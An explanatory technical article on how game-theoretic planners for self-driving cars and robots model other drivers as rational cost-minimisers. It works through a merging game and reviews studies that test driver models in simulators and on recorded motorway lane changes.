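# The assumption that humans and other agents act rationally, and what it means for game-theoretic planning

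## The assumption and a worked merging game

Game-theoretic planning is a group of methods for choosing a machine's actions when the people or machines around it will react to what it does. The planning software, or planner, treats each of the others as an agent with its own aims, predicts what an agent with those aims would do, and chooses the machine's actions accordingly. Much of the research concerns self-driving cars, which have to merge, turn and cross in front of human drivers. Robots that move through crowds or hand objects to people use the same methods.

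The model of the other agent comes from economics, where a rational agent chooses whatever best serves its aims, given what it knows. Engineers express those aims as a cost function, which assigns each course of events a number that the agent wants to keep low. (Many papers use a reward function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The designer doesn't know the other agent's cost function, so they write down a set of candidates in advance. The software then predicts the agent's behaviour by assuming that one of the candidates is correct and that the agent minimises it.

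The assumption is convenient because computers are good at minimising functions. It isn't literally true of people, but engineers use it anyway, so in practice they need to know which part of it fails in a given encounter and how much that harms the plan.

### Why moving obstacles are not enough

In an older design that attributes no aims to other drivers, one module forecasts where every nearby car will go, and a second steers the robot car around those predicted paths. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the drivers in such a system as "unalterable moving obstacles". The forecast doesn't account for what the robot car is about to do, so it leaves out the possibility that a driver will brake to let the car in.

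In a dense crowd, this design can produce a robot that does not move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure in 2010 as the freezing robot problem, and later papers often call it the frozen robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that more precise forecasts do not fix it, although uncertainty about each pedestrian does grow with every second of look-ahead until the possible positions cover the whole floor. Suppose the planner knew every person's path exactly. Each extra person would still take up more of a floor of fixed size, and the paths would stay the same whatever the robot did, so the best remaining route would get worse without limit as the crowd grew. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to force a long detour, even if they would have let the robot through.

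Trautman then sent a robot through a Caltech dining hall 488 times at peak hours. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled people and robot making room for each other. Part of that gap arose because the best planner also modelled the several food stations a diner might be heading for. The planner that predicted people separately was unsafe about twice as often as the cooperative planner without that addition. The runs also showed that freezing is a safety problem, since a robot that finds no way through may take a wild evasive path instead of stopping. One robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

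In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue that milder versions of the problem appear even without a crowd, whenever a robot misjudges how willing a person is to make room. Their example is a doorway wide enough for two, where a robot that expects the pedestrian to walk straight through the middle dodges unnecessarily. The example is a constructed case with no human subjects, but similar problems are familiar in traffic. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) lists cars that never get to merge onto a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. In an interview published by the radio station WUKY (2025), a reporter relayed that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had deliberately made its cars "more confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic.

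In more recent simulations, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) tested several planners, all using the same prediction software, on merging into an occupied adjacent lane (*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*). The planner that predicted the other cars' movements before planning its own completed 37.5% of its merges. A planner that predicted how the other cars would respond to each of its own possible moves, and considered several possible responses, completed 75%.

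Expecting a response can also be dangerous. On an on-ramp in the same study, three simpler planners that also counted on reactions collided in 15% to 25% of runs, compared with 10% for the forecast-first planner and none for the best one. The three had overestimated how often an approaching car would give way. There were few runs and the other cars were also software, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. They match earlier warnings. Trautman thought that a robot that assumed everyone would step aside would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous, and Fisac and colleagues found that a car that treats the human purely as someone who reacts can become undesirably aggressive.

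### Four claims in one assumption

A planner therefore needs a roughly correct model of how the other agent reacts. Let r be the robot's course of action and h the human's. The human's cost is C_θ(r, h), where θ is a list of numbers, called parameters, that specifies which candidate cost function applies. Θ is the set of allowed values of θ, and the corresponding set of cost functions is the hypothesis class. Usually each function in the class is a weighted sum of features the designer has chosen, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, and θ holds the weights. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) give the general form for any number of agents in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*. Each agent has its own parameters from a set fixed in advance, and minimises a total cost summed over time steps, within the limits of what its vehicle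 can do.

The sentence "the driver minimises C_θ for some θ in Θ" sounds like a single claim. A planner that relies on it needs four things to be true:

1. The class contains the driver's actual cost function.
2. The driver minimises that cost function, or comes close.
3. The driver has the information that the modeller credits them with, about the road and about the robot.
4. The solution rule, meaning the rule by which the modeller works out what happens when each agent's best choice depends on the other's, describes how the two really meet.

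Researchers often treat these two failures as one. Mustafa and colleagues, for instance, write that human drivers often violate the assumption of rational behaviour because they may be inconsistent, boundedly rational, or swayed by factors missing from the model. An inconsistent driver is failing to optimise, but a driver swayed by a missing factor may be optimising perfectly well. In that case the model is misspecified, meaning that the true explanation of the behaviour lies outside the set the modeller allows. The two problems need different fixes, since a planner can allow for inconsistency by expecting some noise, while a missing factor pushes behaviour in a consistent direction that noise does not describe.

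### Rules for how agents meet

A best response is the action that minimizes an agent's cost, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy. In continuous problems such as steering, software usually checks a weaker condition. Khan and colleagues use a local version, in which no agent can lower its cost by making a small change to its strategy, though a large change might.

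Nash equilibrium treats the agents symmetrically. In a Stackelberg game, one agent, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, plays a best response. The leader can foresee that response and chooses with it in mind.

Dragan gives three reasons against modelling a person as solving the full game. The computation is intractable. When the human's and the robot's aims differ, there will be many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. Even without these problems, it would be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions. A human modelled as the follower in a Stackelberg game has an easier task, because they only have to react well to what the robot does. But, as Fisac and colleagues point out, the human then has to see or exactly predict the robot's planned path, which is hardly realistic beyond very short horizons.

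### The merging game

A small example shows how much these choices matter. A robot car's goal is to move into a lane where a human driver is approaching. The robot can merge or wait, and the driver can yield or hold speed. The costs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists the robot's cost first and the driver's second.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot merges | 1, 2 | 50, 10 |
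| Robot waits | 5, 2 | 5, 0 |

The driver loses a little time by yielding. A driver who holds speed loses nothing if the robot stays in its lane, but loses 10 if the robot pulls across, because the driver then has to brake hard or swerve. That outcome is far worse for the robot than any delay.

If the robot merges, the driver's best response is to yield, which costs the driver 2, while holding would cost 10. If the robot waits, the driver's best response is to hold, which costs 0, while yielding would cost 2. The robot should merge if the driver yields and wait if the driver holds. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria. The robot prefers the one in which it merges and the driver yields, and the driver prefers the one in which the robot waits and the driver holds. Both players are fully rational in either equilibrium, and nothing in the table favours one over the other.

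In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Each must then be indifferent between their two options, or they would take the better one. Let q be the probability that the driver yields. Merging costs the robot q × 1 + (1 − q) × 50 on average, or 50 − 49q, which equals the cost of waiting, 5, when q = 45/49, about 0.918. Let p be the probability that the robot merges. Holding costs the driver 10p on average, which equals the cost of yielding, 2, when p = 0.2. This equilibrium is an odd forecast of traffic. About 73% of the time, the robot waits while the driver yields, and the gap goes unused. In 1.6% of encounters, the robot merges into a driver who holds. The average costs are 5 for the robot and 2 for the driver, the same as if each gave way every time.

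Letting one agent lead removes the ambiguity. If the robot commits first and the driver sees it, the driver yields to a merge. Merging then costs the robot 1 and waiting costs it 5, so the robot merges. If the driver commits first, holding speed makes the robot wait and costs the driver nothing, so the driver holds speed. In both versions the agents have the same costs, know them and optimise, so the different outcomes come from the order of moves.

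The merge can go wrong when the robot and the driver disagree about who leads. If both act as leader, the robot merges, the driver holds, and the robot incurs a penalty of 50. If both act as follower, each gives way to the other and the gap closes before the robot uses it. Machines can have the same problem with each other. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, describes a video of Waymo, Zoox and Tesla robotaxis facing off in the street. A plausible cause is that they had no common rule for who goes first, though the video alone does not prove it.

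The same table also illustrates the frozen robot. A forecast-first planner predicts what the driver will do without considering how the driver would respond *if the robot merged*. Drivers hold their speed when nobody cuts them off, so the forecast is "hold", merging seems to cost 50, and the robot waits. The driver then holds speed, so the forecast was correct, and more data from such encounters would only confirm it.

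### How rational the driver has to be

Suppose now that the robot does lead, that the driver sees it, and that the table gives the driver's true costs. A perfect optimiser would always yield. Real people are less reliable, and the usual way to allow for that is the Boltzmann model, in which an agent chooses each option with a probability that falls as its cost rises:

P(h | r) = exp(−β C_θ(r, h)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(r, h′))

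The sum runs over all the options h′ open to the agent, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes a perfect optimiser. In between, the worse a mistake is, the less often the agent makes it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula, with rewards in place of costs, for drivers in either role.

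When the robot merges, the driver's cost is 8 units lower for yielding than for holding, so the formula for the probability of yielding reduces to q = 1 / (1 + exp(−8β)). The robot's average cost of merging is again 50 − 49q.

| β | Probability that the driver yields | Robot's average cost of merging | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 25.5 | wait |
| 0.1 | 0.690 | 16.2 | wait |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 9.2 | wait |
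| 0.3 | 0.917 | 5.1 | wait, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 1.9 | merge |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | merge |

Merging is the robot's better choice only if the driver yields with a probability above 45/49, or about 0.918. The driver yields with this same probability in the randomised equilibrium, because it is the probability that makes the robot indifferent. In terms of β, the condition is exp(−8β) < 4/45, or β > ln(11.25)/8, which is about 0.30. Drivers with β of 0.2 and 0.5 both yield most of the time, and a passenger might see little difference between them, but the robot should merge only when the driver's β is 0.5.

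Nobody observes β directly, and it has no fixed scale. Doubling every cost in the first table lowers the threshold to 0.15 without changing anyone's behaviour. Dragan's version of the formula leaves β out, which is the same as setting it to 1 and letting the size of the rewards express how consistent the person is. That is harmless if the rewards come from data that fix their size. But with the invented costs above, leaving β at 1 would produce a car that merges every time.

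The plan fails if more than about one driver in twelve holds speed, for whatever reason, so it can also fail when the other claims are false. If every driver is a perfect optimiser but one in ten has not seen the robot, merging has an average cost of 5.9, which is higher than the cost of waiting. A stubborn driver might dislike giving way so much that yielding has a cost of 12 instead of 2. Holding speed is then this driver's best response to a merge, and the robot will wrongly predict a yield if the class does not include such drivers. A driver who intends to lead also holds speed, expecting the robot to back off. In each case the robot records the same event, in which it moved over and the driver did not slow down.

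That event is nonetheless the robot's main evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a cost function from behaviour, given an assumption about how costs produce behaviour. Dragan presents it as a belief update in which the new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed action under that θ. Suppose the designer adds the stubborn driver to the class, gives the stubborn type and the obliging type from the table equal odds, and sets β at 0.5. The robot then watches the driver hold speed against some other merging car. The obliging type would do that 1.8% of the time and the stubborn type 73% of the time, so this one observation lowers the probability of the obliging type from 50% to about 2%. The predicted chance of a yield falls to 29%, and the robot will wait. The robot would have drawn the same conclusion if the driver had merely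 been looking the other way, because it could only explain the behaviour by one of these two types.

With several agents, the corresponding task is an inverse game, which estimates every agent's cost function from their joint behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is an equilibrium. Khan and colleagues note that existing methods also assume the agents know one another's cost functions, even though the observer does not. If that second assumption is wrong, it causes errors in the estimated cost functions.

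Simulations give some idea of how much worse a robot car does when it plans on its best guess about another driver. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, gave each simulated driver a hidden level of aggressiveness, from cooperative to hostile, which the robot car had to infer while merging or crossing. A planner that treated its current estimate as true succeeded in 78.4% of runs and collided in 5.6%. One that tracked its own uncertainty, sought out informative reactions and kept a wider safety margin while unsure succeeded in 92.9% and collided in 0.9%. A third version, whose safety margin ignored how much the robot had learned, collided least often, in 0.5% of runs, but took 7.9 seconds on average against 5.6. Each run involved only two vehicles, and the driver's aggressiveness stayed constant, so the simulations test planning with an unknown parameter more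 than planning with a wrong model.

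## Cars that plan around a driver's best response

In the merging game, a car that leads has to compare only two rows of a table. A real car chooses its steering and acceleration several times a second, and for every manoeuvre it considers, it has to predict how the other driver would react. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, found a way to do this nearly in real time and tested it on people in a driving simulator. The researchers who developed the later planners described here either built on that paper's assumptions or disputed them.

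### Learning the driver's cost function

The method first learns a reward function for human drivers, before the car meets any of them. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that sets out the method in full, defines this function as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading relative to the road, and closeness to other cars. One person drove in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. Inverse reinforcement learning then found the weights that made this person's driving most probable under the Boltzmann model, with β left out. The planner used those weights for every driver it met afterwards.

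The method fits the weights to a driver who makes mistakes. When the car plans, however, the software predicts the driver's single best action under those weights, as if β were infinite and the driver made no mistakes. Sadigh lists planning with a probabilistic driver as a next step.

### One optimisation inside another

Let r again be the car's plan over a short horizon and h the driver's. The paper uses rewards, but in terms of costs the planner solves two problems, one nested in the other:

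h\*(r) = argmin over h of C_H(r, h)

r\* = argmin over r of C_R(r, h\*(r))

Here argmin means the choice that gives the lowest value. The first line is the driver's best response to a given plan, and the second is the plan that minimizes the car's objective, given that response. The car carries out only the first step of r\*, observes what happened, and solves both problems again.

Trying out every possible r would take far too long, so the software starts with a draft plan and improves it in small steps. For that it needs to know how a small change in the plan affects the car's cost:

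dC_R/dr = ∂C_R/∂r + (∂C_R/∂h) × (dh\*/dr)

The first term is the direct effect. The second is the effect that passes through the driver, and later papers call it the influence term. To get dh\*/dr, Sadigh and colleagues use the fact that the slope of C_H with respect to h is zero at the driver's best response. It has to stay zero when r changes, which gives

dh\*/dr = −(∂²C_H/∂h²)⁻¹ × (∂²C_H/∂h∂r)

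For example, suppose a car has just merged ahead at speed r. The driver behind, travelling at speed h, prefers 30 metres per second but also wants to match the car in front, so the driver's cost is (h − 30)² + 3(h − r)². The best response is h\* = (30 + 3r)/4. The second derivative of the cost with respect to h is 8 and the mixed derivative is −6, so dh\*/dr is 6/8 = 0.75. If the car slows by 4 metres per second, the driver will slow by 3. A planner without the influence term would treat the driver's speed as fixed while adjusting the car's.

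The leader-follower rule simplifies a harder problem. Sadigh begins with a game in which neither side knows the other's reward, and notes that no known method could solve it for continuous steering and acceleration. Sadigh also shares Dragan's objections to modelling people as solving the full game. The thesis therefore uses a simpler model, in which the driver best-responds to the car's plan. In the first version, the driver guesses that plan by extrapolating from the car's recent movements. The final version assumes the driver knows the actual plan, on the grounds that a driver can extrapolate well enough over such a short horizon. A driver modelled this way never speeds up to deter the car from merging, and Sadigh expected the model to fail in adversarial encounters.

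### Ten people in a simulator

Ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, drove against a planner-controlled car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward was similar to the learned human reward, so it mainly avoided collisions and kept its speed up. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term that rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the driver, and the planner had to find a way to produce it.

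When the added term favoured a slower human, the car merged in front of the person, and the person's squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). When it favoured a human further to the left or right, the car straddled two lanes and people went around it on the intended side (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). When it favoured the human crossing an intersection first, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more people went ahead of it (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). The optimisation produced this reversing without anyone programming it as a signal, because the driver model predicted that a person with more room would go.

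The main gain from assuming that the driver responds was that the car could merge ahead of the driver. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts a car that does this, expecting the driver to brake, with one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind.

The simulator study is weaker evidence for the driver model itself. Its two conditions differed in the car's goal, so comparing them doesn't show how much better the best-response model predicts people than a simpler rule such as "drivers brake when someone cuts in". People moved in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. Drivers in a simulator also risk nothing by refusing to brake.

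*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to cars that don't know the driver's reward in advance. The car considers a few candidate rewards and chooses actions partly to learn from the driver's reaction, for example by edging into the next lane. In an eight-person study described in the thesis, participants either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, and it told them apart better when it probed than when it only watched. Probing could also be dangerous, as some versions of the car's reward led it too close to the human's vehicle during the experiments, and even into collisions.

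The researchers created the distracted type manually by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. But a person looking at a phone hasn't seen the car, so the planner again represents a difference in information as a difference in the driver's cost function. For the next second or so, both explanations lead to much the same forecast, that the driver won't brake. The forecasts differ once the driver looks up, because the real person may then brake hard while the modelled one still tolerates a close pass.

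### A longer game with less foresight

Fisac and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2016 planner, doubted that drivers can foresee a car's plan more than a very short time ahead. But a car that looks only half a second ahead can't plan how to overtake, so the researchers split the planning between two layers.

The upper, "strategic" layer solves a five-second game divided into ten steps. At each step the car acts, and the driver sees that action and responds with Boltzmann noise. The next step starts from wherever the two vehicles have ended up. The driver only needs to see what the car is doing now, and can take into account how the car will react later. This gives the driver some influence over the car, which the 2016 model ruled out.

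Fully describing both vehicles takes eight numbers, too many to solve the game on a grid. The simplest version of the upper layer assumes the driver stays in the left lane and keeps only three: the distance between the vehicles along the road, their difference in speed, and the car's sideways position. A second version adds the driver's sideways position. The software works backwards from the final step and stores the expected outcome from every point on the grid.

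The lower, tactical layer plans the next half-second with a realistic model of how the vehicles move. In terms of costs, it minimises

cost over the next 0.5 seconds + expected cost of the long game from there

much as a chess program scores positions that lie beyond its search.

The researchers tested the two-layer planner on a simulated two-lane highway and compared it with the tactical layer alone. In the easy merge, the car started in the right lane, ahead of the driver. Both planners merged in front of the driver, but the two-layer planner did so faster. In the hard merge, the car started behind the driver. The tactical planner overtook the driver but stayed in the right lane, while the two-layer planner completed the merge.

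In the third scenario the car started behind the driver in the same lane and had to overtake. The tactical planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind the driver. The two-layer planner changed lanes, passed the driver and moved back in, reaching 39.94 metres per second (about 144 kilometres per hour), almost 5 metres per second above its target speed. The version that tracked the driver's lane began by coming up close behind the driver, because the long game predicted that the driver would then have a reason to move over. It went around only if the driver stayed in the lane. Tailgating is not good driving, but it followed from the designers' decision to give the car a preference for being ahead of the human.

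A longer horizon alone did not explain the improvement. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner to two seconds and started its search from several steering manoeuvres, which made it too slow for real use. It still failed to overtake. Against a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second, the car kept predicting that the driver would accelerate out of its way, and then had to brake abruptly. Looking further ahead could not correct the planner's false assumption that the driver would adapt to the car's plan ahead of time.

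The influence term also caused trouble. The planners in the main comparison left it out and instead adjusted the two trajectories in turn, each in response to the other. When the researchers put it back for the hard merge, both two-layer versions tried to move over before they had passed the driver, and collided. In some other situations the term made no difference. The amount of noise in the driver model mattered too. With β at 1 the car overtook, and with β below 0.3 it stayed behind, because a less predictable driver made passing riskier. (The resemblance to the threshold in the merging game is a coincidence.)

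These results all come from a few scenarios with one simulated driver. That driver accurately predicted what the car would do in the next half-second, and the planner had a cost function for the driver from the start. The driver is also still a follower, though to a lesser degree, because the car moves first at every step of the long game.

### Counting the driver's inconvenience

A car that knows how drivers will react can also use that knowledge to avoid bothering them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, kept the best-response model and changed what the car minimises:

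C_R = C_self + λ × max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self covers the car's ordinary objectives, such as safety and speed. C_H is the driver's cost when they respond optimally, C_alt is what their cost would have been in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much the difference counts. The difference adds to the car's cost only when the driver is worse off than in the alternative, so making them better off doesn't reduce the car's cost.

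In the merging game, the driver's penalty is 0 if undisturbed and 2 if they yield. The car's penalty is therefore 1 + 2λ for merging and 5 for waiting, so it merges only if λ is below 2. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged in front of another driver, and it merged behind instead if that driver was slightly faster.

The choice of alternative can matter as much as λ. The alternatives considered were a road without the car, a car that acted only to help the driver, and a car that carried on as before. In one scenario, the driver wanted to turn right while the car approached from the left. Under either of the first two alternatives, the car slowed and let the driver go. Under the third, the car went first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway and going first added no inconvenience.

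Sun and colleagues present courtesy partly as a way to allow for irrationality, since people weigh losses more heavily than gains. But they model the driver as a perfect optimiser with a known cost function, and put the extra weight on losses only in the car's cost function. Any error in the driver model also carries over into the courtesy calculation. If the car misclassifies the stubborn driver from the merging game as the obliging one and merges in front, it will count an inconvenience of 2 when the true figure is 10.

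They also asked whether human drivers are courteous to one another. They took 153 recorded lane changes from a California highway and fitted cost functions with and without the courtesy term to 100 of them. On the other 53, the cost function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to those people drove. If this holds more widely, a hypothesis class without courtesy is misspecified for ordinary drivers, and someone who leaves a generous gap will look like a poor optimiser.

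### What a 2026 planner keeps and relaxes

Planners have since moved away from the 2016 assumptions. The method in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) handles more than two agents and gives none of them a fixed role as leader.

| Planner | Driver's cost function | Optimising | Driver's information | Solution rule |
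|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | known, learned from one person | perfect | the car's whole short plan | car leads, driver follows |
| Fisac and colleagues, long game | known | Boltzmann noise | the car's current action | car leads afresh at each step |
| Sun and colleagues | known | perfect | the car's whole short plan | car leads, driver follows |
| Liu and colleagues | estimated from trajectories | noisy, tied to a reference policy | the current state and the others' costs | feedback Nash equilibrium |

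In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy specifies what to do in any state the agents reach, instead of fixing a path at the start. Liu and colleagues keep the familiar weighted sum of features: distance to the goal, closeness to other agents, leaving the lane and control effort. A neural network estimates the weights from recent movements and a map, if one is available.

They allow for imperfect optimising by adding a penalty to each agent's cost. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the agent's strategy and a reference policy. (This λ is unrelated to the courtesy weight.) If π₀ is the reference policy and Q(u) is the cost of taking action u now and then playing on, the best strategy is

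π(u) ∝ π₀(u) × exp(−Q(u)/λ)

If the reference gives every action the same probability, this reduces to the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. Otherwise the agent favours actions that do well on its objective and are also likely under the reference. As λ grows, the agent stays closer to the reference and optimises less freely.

Earlier planners of this kind fixed λ for each agent. Liu and colleagues let it rise as the agent gets closer to an obstacle or another agent. In their merging example, it was about 4.85 near the merge point and 1.02 near the goal. The software centres the reference policy on the current draft of the trajectories, which starts from an expert demonstration, and sets its spread using the same estimated costs. The policy therefore provides limited evidence about how people depart from optimal driving.

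In 50 simulated trials of a five-vehicle ramp merge, the full planner had no collisions. The same planner with λ fixed had one, an earlier KL-regularised planner had two, a Nash solver with fully rational agents and fixed trajectories had three, and a planner that forecast constant speeds before choosing its own path had six. The full planner's lead over the last of these is more persuasive than its one-collision lead over the fixed-λ version. When 20 agents had to swap places, the full planner had 4 collisions, the forecast-first planner 12 and the Nash solver 15. With only two agents the methods performed about equally well, so the full planner's added complexity seems to matter mainly in crowds.

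The simulated demonstrations came from agents whose costs used the same features as the planner's hypothesis class. The trials could therefore test whether the network recovered the right weights, but not what happens when people care about something the designers left out. Liu and colleagues also trained the method on demonstrations people gave by joystick, then ran it on two small wheeled robots sharing a floor with one human participant. Planning took 35 milliseconds per step on average, fast enough for the robots to replan ten times a second.

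## A driver model learned from data, tested on real lane changes

The planners in the previous section were tested with simulated drivers or small numbers of people, mostly in driving simulators. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) argued that such tests provide little evidence about real traffic, partly because the simulated drivers often follow models that nobody has checked. They proposed testing the driver model on its own, against recordings of ordinary traffic, before building a planner on it. They did this with the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues, who had published enough mathematics and code for others to rebuild it.

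### One set of weights per lane change

The recordings came from highD, a public collection of drone footage of German motorways. A typical vehicle is in view for about 14 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues used all 5,581 single lane changes to the left in 57 recordings, so the test covered only manoeuvres that the model had some chance of explaining. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward had no term for that rule.

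The reward had four features, each with a weight θ:

R = θ₁(v − v_d)² + θ₂ exp(−c(y − y_lane)²) + θ₃ exp(−c(y − y_edge)²) + θ₄G(x, y)

The first feature compares the car's speed v with the driver's desired speed v_d. The second and third depend on the car's sideways distance from the lane centre and from the road edge. The fourth, G, is a bell-shaped function around another vehicle, highest where the two vehicles' centres coincide. The researchers fixed the shapes of these features in advance and used inverse reinforcement learning only to find the weights. They didn't know the drivers' desired speeds, so they set v_d to the highest speed recorded for each car.

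The software fitted the weights to each lane change separately, and it failed on 2,302 of them, or 41%. In 97% of the failures, it was pushing the weight on desired speed upwards at least ten times as hard as any other weight. None of the 100 successful fits that the researchers checked showed this pattern. If the weight on desired speed becomes positive, the model implies that the driver likes missing their desired speed, and the likelihood formula can require the logarithm of a negative number.

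The probable cause is the speed feature. A car reaches its highest recorded speed only briefly, so by this measure almost every driver falls short almost all the time. The fit also assumed that drivers control their speed directly, as if a car could jump from 25 to 30 metres per second between two video frames. A simplified calculation with the speed feature alone shows why this matters. If d is the shortfall, the log-likelihood of the driver's speed at one moment is, apart from a constant,

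θ₁d² + ½ log(−θ₁)

This is highest at θ₁ = −1/(2d²), which is −0.02 for a driver 5 metres per second below their maximum. The best weight is so close to zero that a slightly oversized step makes it positive and ends the fit. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that forbidding positive weights might have prevented these failures, but left that for later work.

### What the fitted drivers did

That left 3,279 sets of weights. For each set, the researchers placed a software agent where the human driver had started, and the agent chose whatever maximised the reward defined by those weights.

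| Outcome | Agents | Share of agents | Share of the human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

If an agent changed lanes and then hit another car, the outcome counts as a collision. With the failed fits included, the method reproduced 24% of the original lane changes.

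Siebinga and colleagues call this a best case for the model because each agent drove in the same scene from which its weights were learned. Each agent also had the exact future paths of surrounding vehicles, which no planner on a real road would have.

Even the agents that changed lanes did so later than people. Time-to-collision is the time until a car would hit the one ahead if both kept their speed. At the moment of the lane change, its inverse averaged 0.47 per second for the agents and 0.19 for the humans, or roughly 2 and 5 seconds. The difference was statistically clear but modest compared with the variation between drivers. A robot car that relied on this model would expect people to be more aggressive than they are, and might drive too cautiously. Lane changes that the model misses are more dangerous, because the car might accelerate into a space that a driver is about to enter.

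### How avoiding a crash became indifference to crashing

The researchers replayed a random selection of runs and found that in many of the collisions, the human had pulled out into a part of the left lane covered by the bump around another car. With one of the two shapes that did best in their preliminary search, a car 15 metres ahead counts 61% as much as one in exactly the same place as the human's car. The model can fit such moves only if collisions have a low weight.

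With that low weight, the agent still lost reward by changing lanes in the same scene, so it stayed in its lane. When it caught up with the car in front, the collision term was too weak to make it brake, and it hit the car. The human had changed lanes to pass a slower vehicle safely, but the fitted weights described a driver who cared little about hitting it.

Siebinga and colleagues conclude that learning the weights can make a flawed reward worse. They expect that an agent with the same features but hand-chosen weights would change lanes at slightly the wrong moment. They also describe drivers who join a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a truck far ahead. That manoeuvre brings no benefit within the agent's planning horizon, whatever the weights.

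### Features, horizon, dynamics or optimising

The experiment barely tests two of the four claims behind the planners. The agents had more information than the humans, so missing information can't explain the agents' crashes. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths without reacting to the agents, so there was no game to solve. The remaining possible causes are the class of reward functions, the optimisation, and some engineering choices separate from both.

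The researchers mostly blame the features, and their argument is convincing for the collision term. The distance feature has the same value for a car 15 metres ahead that is pulling away and one 15 metres ahead that is much slower, though only the second is an emergency. Neither new weights nor more data can change that, so they recommend a feature based on time-to-collision instead. The features may also explain why some of the agents left the road. Every lane change to the left brings a car closer to the left edge, and because the weights could take either sign, the fit could have accounted for the manoeuvre by rewarding closeness to that edge.

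But the short planning horizon could explain much of the same behaviour. The agents planned five steps ahead, as in the original planner, but each step was one video frame, so they looked only 0.2 seconds ahead. In that time, a car at the average recorded speed travels 6 metres forwards and, at the highest sideways acceleration the researchers allowed, about 3 centimetres sideways. A lane change first takes a car away from the centre of its lane, and the benefit comes seconds later, so the agents' calculations never included it. Siebinga and colleagues list the short horizon as a limitation and did not try a longer one, so their results don't show how many of the crashes a five-second plan would have prevented.

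A short planning horizon can make rewards easier to estimate. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a horizon shorter than the true one often improves the estimate when data are scarce, because it reduces overfitting. In the simulated merges of *Human irrationality* (2021), rewards were easier to infer from short-sighted drivers than from far-sighted ones, provided the modeller knew how short-sighted they were. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) warns that if the modeller has the horizon wrong, there may be no reward that reproduces the behaviour, or the one that does may not be the agent's true reward.

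Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, which models 47 people overtaking in a highway simulator. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight correctly predicted 62.9% of people's actions in traffic scenes kept out of the training data. Limiting foresight to 2.4 seconds raised the figure to 65.4%, and letting it vary between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds depending on the traffic raised it to 71.8%. Some of that last gain came from a more flexible model, since the same components with a fixed mixture for each run reached 67.5%.

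Software that copied people's actions without assuming any reward reached 79.4%, so the horizon was not the whole problem. When the software drove by itself, though, the reward-based model came slightly closer to people's rate of clearing the traffic.

The simplified dynamics in the motorway test probably also made matters worse. The weights were learned as if drivers controlled speed directly, but the agents that used them controlled acceleration. The agents could also accelerate forwards at up to 20 metres per second squared, the highest value in the recordings, which would take a car from standstill to 100 kilometres per hour in 1.4 seconds.

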